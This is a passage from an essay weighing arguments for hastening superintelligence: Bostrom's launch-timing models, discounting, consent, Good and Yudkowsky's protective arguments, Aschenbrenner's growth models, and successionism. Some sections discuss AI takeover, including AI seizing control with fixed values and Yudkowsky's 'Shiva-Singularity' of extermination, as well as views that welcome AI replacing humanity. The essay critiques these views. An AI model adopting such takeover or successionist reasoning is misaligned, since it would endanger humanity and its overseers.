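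Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of military force, which Torres condemns in Yudkowsky's treaty. Torres and Yudkowsky now favor similar policies, but Yudkowsky seems to want superintelligence once people know how to build it safely, while Torres rejects the future it is supposed to bring.

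## Hastening to save people who would die while waiting

One reason to want a singularity soon is that it might save people who are alive now. In his Principles (2000), Yudkowsky put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. Bostrom (2026) puts it at 170,000, or about 62 million a year. The argument for haste based on these deaths has four premises.

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing.
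2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted would prevent most of these deaths.
3. Each day of delay therefore costs something like that many lives.
4. Delay also makes the launch safer, but not by enough to make up for the lives it costs.

Whether delay saves lives on balance depends on how fast the risk falls. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. Another year of waiting therefore saves more living people than it loses if it lowers the chance of a launch that kills everyone by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting another year is well worth it when the risk is 20%, because the risk falls by two points, but not when the risk is 2%, because it falls by only 0.2 points.

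Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt at this calculation. It surprised many readers because Bostrom was best known for warning about human extinction. The paper takes the person-affecting view throughout, so it counts only people who already exist. He had planned to add an analysis from the impersonal view, but he set it aside and says he might never do it.

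### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison some critics make between AI development and Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe, while a person who declines superintelligence will still die. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He prefers to compare the choice to heart surgery for a patient who can expect to live several more months without it. Besides the chance of a better surgeon, her decision depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she values later years, and how much healthier she would be afterwards. Each of these becomes a parameter in his models.

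Bostrom's patient analogy is right that waiting is dangerous, but it exaggerates the urgency, because the patient has months left and the average person has about 40 years. It also blurs two meanings of "everyone dies". Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die, mostly leaving other people behind, whereas a launch that goes wrong would kill everyone at once. These outcomes are close to equivalent only if all that matters is how long existing people live.

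Two versions of the paper differ on how much the analogy establishes. In the one on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the one he posted for discussion, he writes only that this is "plausible", which is easier to defend.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. His figure of 40 remaining years without it comes from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

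(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be 33%.

The paper's 97% figure has little bearing on timing, because it assumes the alternative is to go without superintelligence forever. It also comes from an average that ignores how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies rather than the chance that everyone does. One commenter pointed out that this would justify a treatment that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, which exceeds the baseline of 40, so the calculation favors the treatment, though few people would approve of it. Someone could reply that a gamble everybody shares is fairer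 than a plan that sacrifices most people for a few. I think that is right, but the reply relies on fairness, which the calculation leaves out.

### How long to wait

The timing model lets people wait for a safer launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. A launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate *r*. In Bostrom's model, a person's expected remaining life if the launch comes in year *t* is

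*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the life expectancy that follows success. To find the best date, differentiate *E*(*t*) and set the result to zero. After cancelling, this leaves

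*p*₀e^(−*rt*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The left side is the risk at launch, so waiting pays for as long as the risk is higher than the right side. Solving for *t* gives the best waiting time:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1400, the launch should happen when the risk has dropped to 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, which takes about 9.4 years. A person's life expectancy would be 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 years with this delay.

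The starting risk *p*₀ does not appear in the formula for the risk at launch, so a higher starting risk lengthens the best wait without changing the risk at launch. Someone who starts at 80% should wait 13.8 years instead of 9.4, but should still launch at 18.6%. If the starting risk is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
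|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. That repeats the neighbouring cell, and the formula gives 31.4.)

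Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, so both pessimists and optimists about safety research could support haste. When progress is very slow, people die during each year of waiting and the risk hardly falls. When it is very fast, the risk reaches an acceptable level within a year or two. With a starting risk of 50%, nobody should wait at all if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. The optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.6% a year.

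### Who dies during the wait

In the model, 1/40 of people, or 2.5%, die each year. That would be more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the number implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The model overstates deaths because it treats the risk of death as the same at every age. People are unlikely to die while young and much more likely to die later, so they can have an average of 40 years left even if few of them die in the next decade.

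This matters because the case for waiting one more year depends on how many people will die in that year. With a death rate of 0.75% in the formula, the acceptable risk at launch in the worked example falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20. That overcorrects, because the death rate among people now alive will climb as they age, so the best wait is probably somewhere between the two. The correction favours delay without any change in Bostrom's values or his view of AI.

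It also shows how much the answer depends on a person's age. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the formula gives a wait of four months and a launch at 48% risk for someone with about ten years to live, and a wait of 12.7 years and a launch at 13% risk for someone with 60 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. If only length of life counts, she loses nothing by waiting another year and gains from any fall in the risk.

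Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick, the poor and the miserable have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, a position called prioritarianism, and that this would make the best launch date earlier. He also argues that people in poor countries have less time left, despite being younger on average, because their lives are shorter.

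It is less obvious whether the old are worse off, because they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, so the years a person has already lived should not count against them. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries favours older people because the young can expect to benefit from decades of further medical progress.

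Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. This would favour the young and lengthen the best delay considerably. He rejects the idea, and suggests that late years seem less valuable because people now spend them ill, lonely or in pain. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not about whether they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

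### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The first models value a year of life far in the future as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth as much. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33, and the original 40 about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. In the timing example, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting matters much more when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it changes the best choice in Bostrom's tables from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years, by which time nearly everyone the argument was meant to save would be dead.

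Bostrom says that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true if safety research goes reasonably well, but these cases show that a 3% rate is enough to produce such delays when the research goes badly.

If life after superintelligence would also be better, the launch should come sooner. When it is twice as good, the wait in the example falls to 6.7 years at the same discount rate. Even an infinitely good future would justify a wait of about 3.6 years, because a better future makes it more important to reach it at all, as well as to reach it early. If life after the launch is no better than life now, a higher discount rate lengthens the wait, with rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% giving 10.4, 11.3 and 12.5 years. If it is twice as good, a higher rate shortens the wait, and the same rates give 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years, because an impatient person dislikes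 postponing the improvement.

Most people are also averse to risk. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. He represents this by giving each extra year less value than the one before, using the function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ measures the aversion. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This lengthens the wait in the example from 6.7 years to 8.4, when launching carries a 20.6% risk.

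That is a small change, perhaps because 0.26 is a small amount of aversion. A person with this γ and no discounting would accept a 50% chance of immediate death if the other outcome were a life a little over two and a half times as long. I doubt many people would. The estimates behind the figure come from research on the value of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how well they apply to a gamble between sudden death and a life of fourteen centuries.

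### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they could then probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He therefore considers the time until the system exists separately from any pause between that point and full deployment.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk nearly halves within the first 16 months. If the system existed today and the risk fell by 5% a year in the five-year stage, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

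All three pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends. The finding that a short pause is best therefore depends largely on the assumption that safety progress is fast for a short time and then slows. The assumption is reasonable, since it is hard to test a system nobody has built. But the lengths of the stages and their rates of progress are guesses, and a burst of progress lasting five years would support a much longer pause.

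The same assumption supports building the system itself sooner. Suppose it is five years away by default, safety progress until then is 5% a year, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If people could choose when to build and when to launch it, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before the default date. At a starting risk of 80%, the launch would come 2.2 years after the default date. This is the reasoning behind his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

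This plan is dangerous if people hurry to build the system and competition then prevents the pause. In the 50% example, they would launch at a risk of 50%, compared with about 26% after the pause. An unhurried launch after five years would have carried a risk of about 39%, even without a pause. Anyone who favors building the system quickly therefore needs good reason to think that the pause will happen. Bostrom thinks the pause may be easier to influence than when the system becomes available, though he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong.

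A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another model, Bostrom supposes that the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a further 20%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk will probably fail repeatedly, while one with a 10% risk will usually pass, making its results hard to distinguish from those of a system with a 20% risk.

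Tests can delay the launch or bring it forward. When later progress is slow, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When later progress is faster, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected value rises in both cases because developers can release systems that look safe and hold back those that don't. They couldn't do this with a fixed launch date, so anyone who accepts the model should prefer a rule that bases the launch on evidence to a two-year pause or an immediate launch. Bostrom acknowledges that the rule is useless if developers ignore failed tests.

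### How much a success would add

In the basic timing model, replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a much longer life barely changes the best time to launch. If success abolished death completely, the wait in the worked example would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a very long life raises the value of reaching the launch and the value of surviving it by almost the same proportion. Some readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one thought, wrongly for this model, that a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

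If superintelligence gave people only 60 remaining years instead of 40, the best wait would be about 19.5 years and the acceptable risk about 6%. The argument for haste therefore requires something close to a cure for ageing, though not immortality. It also requires most people to receive the treatment. Bostrom's models give everyone the same benefit, but if only the rich or the citizens of one country were treated, the rest of humanity would bear the risk for much less in return.

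The cure might also arrive some time after the launch. Bostrom doesn't expect AI short of superintelligence to reduce deaths quickly, because ordinary medical advances need long clinical trials and then more time to reach large numbers of people. Some of that delay could remain after superintelligence arrives. A lag of ten years would barely change the best launch date for the average person, since it would postpone the benefit equally for an early or a late launch. But it would exclude many of the people whose deaths make the argument so moving, such as someone who will die next month even if the launch is tomorrow.

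Several commenters objected that some outcomes are worse than death. The people who control a superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or to torture them. The models cannot represent such outcomes because they give a failed launch a value of zero. If a failure were as bad as a success is good, the acceptable risk in the worked example would halve to 9.3% and the wait would be about 16 years. No one knows how likely such outcomes are, but medicine that can rebuild a body could also keep a person alive to suffer, so it seems arbitrary to include only the first possibility.

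### Future people

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay against accelerating AI, calls the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the huge number of people who might live in the far future. He suspects that the restriction gives Bostrom deniability, because Bostrom can tell critics that the conclusion merely follows from one assumption, while readers remember that a famous philosopher thinks people should hurry. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future people for a future that may never come.

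In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or as one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes, and thinks it is worth working out what each theory implies. He also conceded that people may quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, as one critic predicted. The abstract says that the analysis takes a person-affecting stance, but it presents the surgery analogy without making it conditional on that stance.

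Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. This is unfair, because the view gives weight to every living person's interests, not just one's own. The same commenter made a better objection about past generations. Suppose people in 1800 could have taken a gamble with a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction. Their expected remaining life would have been 56 years, more than most of them could otherwise expect, so under the now-or-never model they should have accepted. If they had, almost certainly none of us would exist. A defender can consistently reply that nobody would have been wronged by not existing, but most people will see the example as a reason to give future generations at least some weight.

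Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference. One commenter suggested asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, this would extend the delay from 9.4 to about 19.6 years and cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. Giving up only 1% would allow a delay of about 12 years, with a risk of 14%. Life expectancy changes very little near its peak, so a moderate delay beyond the date that is best for existing people shortens their expected lives only slightly. This seems to me the most useful result in the discussion, because hardly anyone holds a pure person-affecting view.

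### The wish that the world should go on

Existing people also care about things other than how long and how well they live. A commenter mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that love for children favours a later launch, but love for parents favours an earlier one, so family ties might roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, which most of them hardly do now. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

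I don't think he can set it aside so easily. A woman who wants humanity to survive her has that desire now, and extinction would frustrate it. If she is an existing person whose interests matter, then this interest matters too, unless interests consist only of experiences and years of life. The models assume that they do, but this is a separate assumption from the person-affecting view, which limits only whose interests count.

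Häggström makes a similar complaint. He guesses that ordinary people, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of the model could answer that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism and is unwilling to accept it for a gamble on everyone's life.

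The evidence on how much people care about posterity is mixed. One participant in the discussion argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and pointed to falling birth rates around the world. But a couple without children may still be horrified by the idea of no more children being born anywhere. Governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, yet they plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. This suggests that people care less about the future than about the present, but not that they are indifferent to extinction.

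### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but humanity can't give consent the way a single patient can, and a launch would affect everyone, including those who refused. Häggström argued in a 2025 paper that informed consent is essential before anyone takes such a risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a prohibition. He notes that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper and finds the omission shockingly elitist.

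In his replies, Bostrom said that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone else to work out the odds. His models describe how different choices would affect people, whoever ought to make the choice. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is worth knowing which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Häggström particularly fears that people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will read the paper as encouragement to press ahead.

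People who would die during a pause have not agreed to it either. If a launch needs a worldwide majority but a delay needs nobody's approval, an 85-year-old who wants to take the risk can reasonably ask why her vote can help block a launch but not a delay. One answer is that most people could still vote for a launch next year, while extinction would leave no one able to choose. That supports some difference in how launches and delays are approved, but it does little for the 85-year-old, and the argument weakens as the delay gets longer.

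### If medicine treats ageing first

Deaths during a delay count against waiting only if preventing them requires superintelligence. If researchers found treatments that halved the yearly death rate without superintelligence, the best wait in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the acceptable risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%.

Bostrom discusses a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as would die now during a wait of less than ten years. The treatment would not need to exist yet, because a reliable prospect of it would already raise life expectancy. He also models a fall in the death rate to 1/1400 once the system is available. With a starting risk of 50% and slow later safety progress, the best pause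 rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. Even when nobody is dying, launching eventually can still be best if life after superintelligence would be much better and safety research keeps making progress.

The death rate could also rise, because AI systems just short of superintelligence might make it easier to build biological weapons or might help to start a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause in the same scenario would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom thinks a sudden change at this stage is more likely to be for the worse, since new treatments take years to reach most patients. He considers a medical breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

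One commenter complained that the paper treats medical progress without superintelligence as a variation to test the model, and never estimates how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because a 30-year-old deciding whether to accept an 18.6% risk would want to know her chances of living to see a treatment for ageing without superintelligence. Commenters also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing or cryonics would justify a later launch. He thought cryonics might already preserve people well enough, but very few people want it, and progress on ageing had so far been slow. He suggested that AI might speed up work on ageing before it reached superintelligence, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

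## Hastening because of other dangers, or for the sake of greater minds

Two other reasons to hasten the singularity would remain even if doctors could already treat ageing. One is that humanity may destroy itself by some other means while it waits, and superintelligence could prevent this. The other is that superintelligent minds, or progress in general, would be valuable in themselves, perhaps even if no people lived to see them.

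### Good's survival claim and his change of mind

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat connects the opening claim of Good's 1965 paper, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", to Good's life. During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where early computing machines helped defeat Germany. He wrote the paper soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In Barrat's reading, Good thought only better thinking could solve problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and that machines would have to supply it.

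Good had never assumed that such machines would be safe. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) expected them to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. They would therefore need to give political and economic advice to compensate for these problems. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

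In 1998, Good wrote a short third-person biography of himself for an award from a computing society, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. According to Barrat, who got a copy from Good's former assistant, it said that Good now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

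Good's suspicion, written in an unread note, is weak evidence about AI, but his reason for it deserves attention. His original claim depended on the machine being docile, and countries that are racing each other have little time to check whether it is. Humanity had also survived another 33 years without an ultraintelligent machine by 1998, which is some evidence against the original claim, though that survival may have been luck.

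### A superweapon or a superintelligence

In 2000, Yudkowsky made a sharper version of the protective argument. He wrote that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can choose only which comes first. He argued that they should build the superintelligence first, because an intelligence can at least have a conscience, so people can rely on it not to be blindly destructive.

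The weapon he meant was nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom. He believed it would inevitably lead to a very short global war, and he treated its arrival as a deadline for building AI.

An intelligence can have a conscience, but the argument gives people too little reason to rely on its having one. A superintelligence without a conscience could be worse than a superweapon, which needs somebody to fire it and may leave survivors. The order Yudkowsky recommended is safer only if the machine is likely enough to be benevolent, and by 2001 he was no longer sure it would be.

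Another option is to slow down nanotechnology itself. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Yudkowsky rejected it, partly because he thought rogue states or terrorists would develop nanotechnology anyway. He also feared that a ban on nanotechnology would lead to a ban on AI, and he noted that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. But he supported efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading once they existed, so he accepted that governments can sometimes limit a danger without removing it.

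The deadline now looks wrong. More than a quarter of a century later, nobody has built the machines he feared, while AI has advanced greatly. Anyone who had cut corners on safety to beat nanotechnology would have taken a risk for nothing. Supporters of haste can cite engineered pandemics instead, but they need a new estimate of how soon that danger will arrive and how bad it will be.

### With great care, as soon as possible

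Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a more careful case for the same order. He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. Superintelligence could help reduce or eliminate the danger from nanotechnology if it comes first, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive that danger and then face superintelligence too. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

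Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If it comes second, the chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous in both cases. If the extra time reduced its risk from 30% to 10%, coming second would give a chance of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is slightly better than coming first. Taking "great care" therefore conflicts with developing superintelligence "as soon as possible", and Bostrom does not say in his paper how much delay extra care is worth.

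His argument and Yudkowsky's both hold only if the other dangers are large, superintelligence would remove them, and AI does not add much to them before then.

Other dangers count in favor of haste only for the years it would save. A common benchmark for the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, so having superintelligence ten years earlier would avoid a risk of about 1%. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% has a much stronger reason to hurry. Nobody can measure this risk directly, and people who argue about haste often start from estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

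Superintelligence could probably remove many dangers if it worked as intended. Bostrom expected it to develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Such weapons would end the threat of nuclear war, but a government that saw a rival about to acquire them would have a reason to attack first. He also expected superintelligence to quickly develop mature nanotechnology, the same technology it is supposed to protect people from. Superintelligence would help only if whoever controlled it used the nanotechnology well, and Bostrom warned that its makers might design it to serve only a small group.

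The premise that AI adds little danger of its own is the hardest to defend. Goff (2025) ranks existential risks by the response they call for. Nuclear war and catastrophes from nanotechnology or synthetic biology call for programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project, while misaligned AI ranks a level higher and calls for major command-and-control regulation. On this ranking, the AI that is meant to protect against the other dangers is more dangerous than they are. Weaker AI systems may also raise the risk from biological weapons before anything exists that could stop them. Supporters of haste can answer that these dangerous years will come anyway and that it is better to get through them quickly. An economic model gives this answer some support.

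### Growing out of danger

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked whether a richer world is a safer one. In this model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is

δ = *k* × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β),

where *C* is the world's total consumption, *H* is its total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection or nuclear disarmament, and *k* is a constant. Consumption raises the risk because it comes with dangerous technologies. The exponents ε and β determine how strongly each side acts. With the sample values of 0.4 and 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises the risk by about 7%. A society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would therefore become more and more dangerous as it grew, and would eventually destroy itself.

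It can escape because rich people care more about staying alive. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but people enjoy an extra year of life more as they get richer. In the model, someone who consumes $20,000 a year might value a year of life at $80,000. If her consumption rises fourfold to $80,000, that value rises tenfold to $800,000. So as the world grows richer, workers and scientists move from producing consumer goods to improving safety. The yearly risk rises for a long time, then falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

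Humanity's chance of long-run survival depends on the area under this curve. Faster growth makes the risk climb sooner, but it also makes it peak and decline sooner. In the main simulation, which starts from a risk of 0.1% a year, the long-run chance of survival is 19.3%. If the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1% for 30 years, leaving the economy permanently larger, the chance rises to 20.8%. A temporary boom lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds danger without making anyone richer in the long run.

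The result is fragile. If risk grows too fast with the size of the economy and research becomes difficult too quickly, no amount of safety spending prevents an eventual catastrophe. With β still at 0.3 and the low end of the published estimates for research, raising ε from 0.4 to 0.5 makes catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner describes this case as surprisingly possible. The simulation also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, given how impatient people are, but he concedes that real countries probably won't, since each benefits from what the others spend. The curve also takes centuries to turn downward. Someone looking at the data hundreds of years after the speed-up would still conclude that it had made the world more dangerous, so nobody can check the prediction in time to use it.

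Critics have also questioned whether wealth leads to caution. In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that countries, however rich, spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while their citizens were becoming richer, which fits this objection better than the model. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a paper by Thorstad covers another objection, that the worst risks plausibly come from technology rather than consumption. If so, people could slow the dangerous technologies without becoming poorer.

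A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that society could make better use of the same curve by keeping its present growth rate and spending a larger share of its income on safety, which would lower the peak without first raising the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly treats such economic models as a reason to prioritize safety over faster growth, other things being equal, though it also presents the case for acceleration.

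### From economic growth to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed the argument further, finding that speeding up all technology equally tends to lower the total risk, partly because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. Acceleration typically increases the risk only if policy fails badly or if the acceleration is itself dangerous. The newsletter *AI acceleration* presented their paper as support for the idea that faster AI may be safer.

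This is a large step, since speeding up AI differs from speeding up all technology equally. Superintelligence also brings a transition risk, and reaching it sooner does not reduce that risk. In the 2019 simulation, a one-off launch risk of just over 7% would cancel the gain from 30 years of faster growth. Superintelligence might speed up growth far more and so bring a larger gain, but the model cannot show whether that gain would be worth the risk.

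Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) have since made the point more cautiously and more convincingly. If any risky technology already exists, halting growth is not safe, because the existing danger continues every year. The growth rate that minimises risk is therefore typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether. But growth above that rate would increase risk, and the argument gives little guidance on which technologies should grow fastest.

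*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) is less favourable to accelerationists. It models what a typical person would choose if transformative AI brought both great wealth and a risk of extinction. She would spend heavily on reducing the risk, and in some cases she would prefer that nobody developed such AI at all. Growiec and Prettner also identify a gap in the comparison with pollution. The curve bends because people notice the danger and respond, but that response may never come if AI systems take control with fixed values before people notice. Aschenbrenner's process needs centuries of growing wealth and caution, but an intelligence explosion might allow only a few years.

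### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky also considered whether superintelligence might be worth wanting even if it protected nobody. He imagined a case in which people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including its builders, and called it a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction. He thought it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. He did not find the prospect attractive, but dying while creating something better seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

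The argument assumes people have no better option, but, as with Bostrom's surgery analogy, deaths from old age are not equivalent to extinction. It also assumes that whatever replaces humanity would be better. Yudkowsky even suggested that superintelligences might be right if they chose to destroy people, and that people clever enough to understand the reasons might agree and kill themselves.

This view treats superior intelligence as superior moral authority, so Wood's doubts about superethical machines apply here. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral reasoning, but its designers would determine its goals, and its only goal might be to manufacture paperclips. So if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, that alone would not show that humanity deserved it.

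### Successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a less dramatic case for successors in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, then quietly fade away like aged parents as the machines became independent. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

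Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), made a similar argument when speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop AI research, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain most of the resources and power. He concluded that either digital minds or augmented humans will succeed people as they are now. He thought people could choose whether to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

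*What Is the Singularity?* (Chu, 2014) gave the idea a more religious tone. Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, thinks humanity has a "transitory role" in cosmic evolution and that trying to maximise human happiness goes against the "will" of the universe. But he imagines that later beings might keep humans alive, which would be far less of a burden to them than a goldfish is to us.

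These writers differ from people who want superintelligence for humanity's benefit. Bostrom, for example, argues for haste on behalf of people who would otherwise die. Häggström strongly opposes that argument, but he made clear in 2026 that Bostrom had not joined the "AI successionists", who favour replacing the human race with AI. If everyone died, a successionist might still have achieved their goal, but someone who wanted AI to cure diseases would have failed.

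The best argument for creating successors to humanity appeals to fairness. Most people would reject the idea that intelligent aliens matter less than humans simply because they are not human, and it is hard to see why a silicon mind should be treated differently. *Homo erectus* might have preferred a world without us, but few people now think that world would have been better. Parents also accept that their children will differ from them, sometimes in ways they dislike.

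That gives people a reason to welcome new minds, but not to accept their own replacement. Children do not normally kill their parents, and parents who expected it would be right to object. Bostrom noted in 2003 that if superintelligence brings vast benefits, even a tiny share could give every person a very long and good life. A successor could therefore let people live well while giving up almost nothing. Exterminating them anyway would be strong evidence that it was not a worthy successor.

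### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. According to an early statement of its principles, the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase Chu had used eight years earlier.

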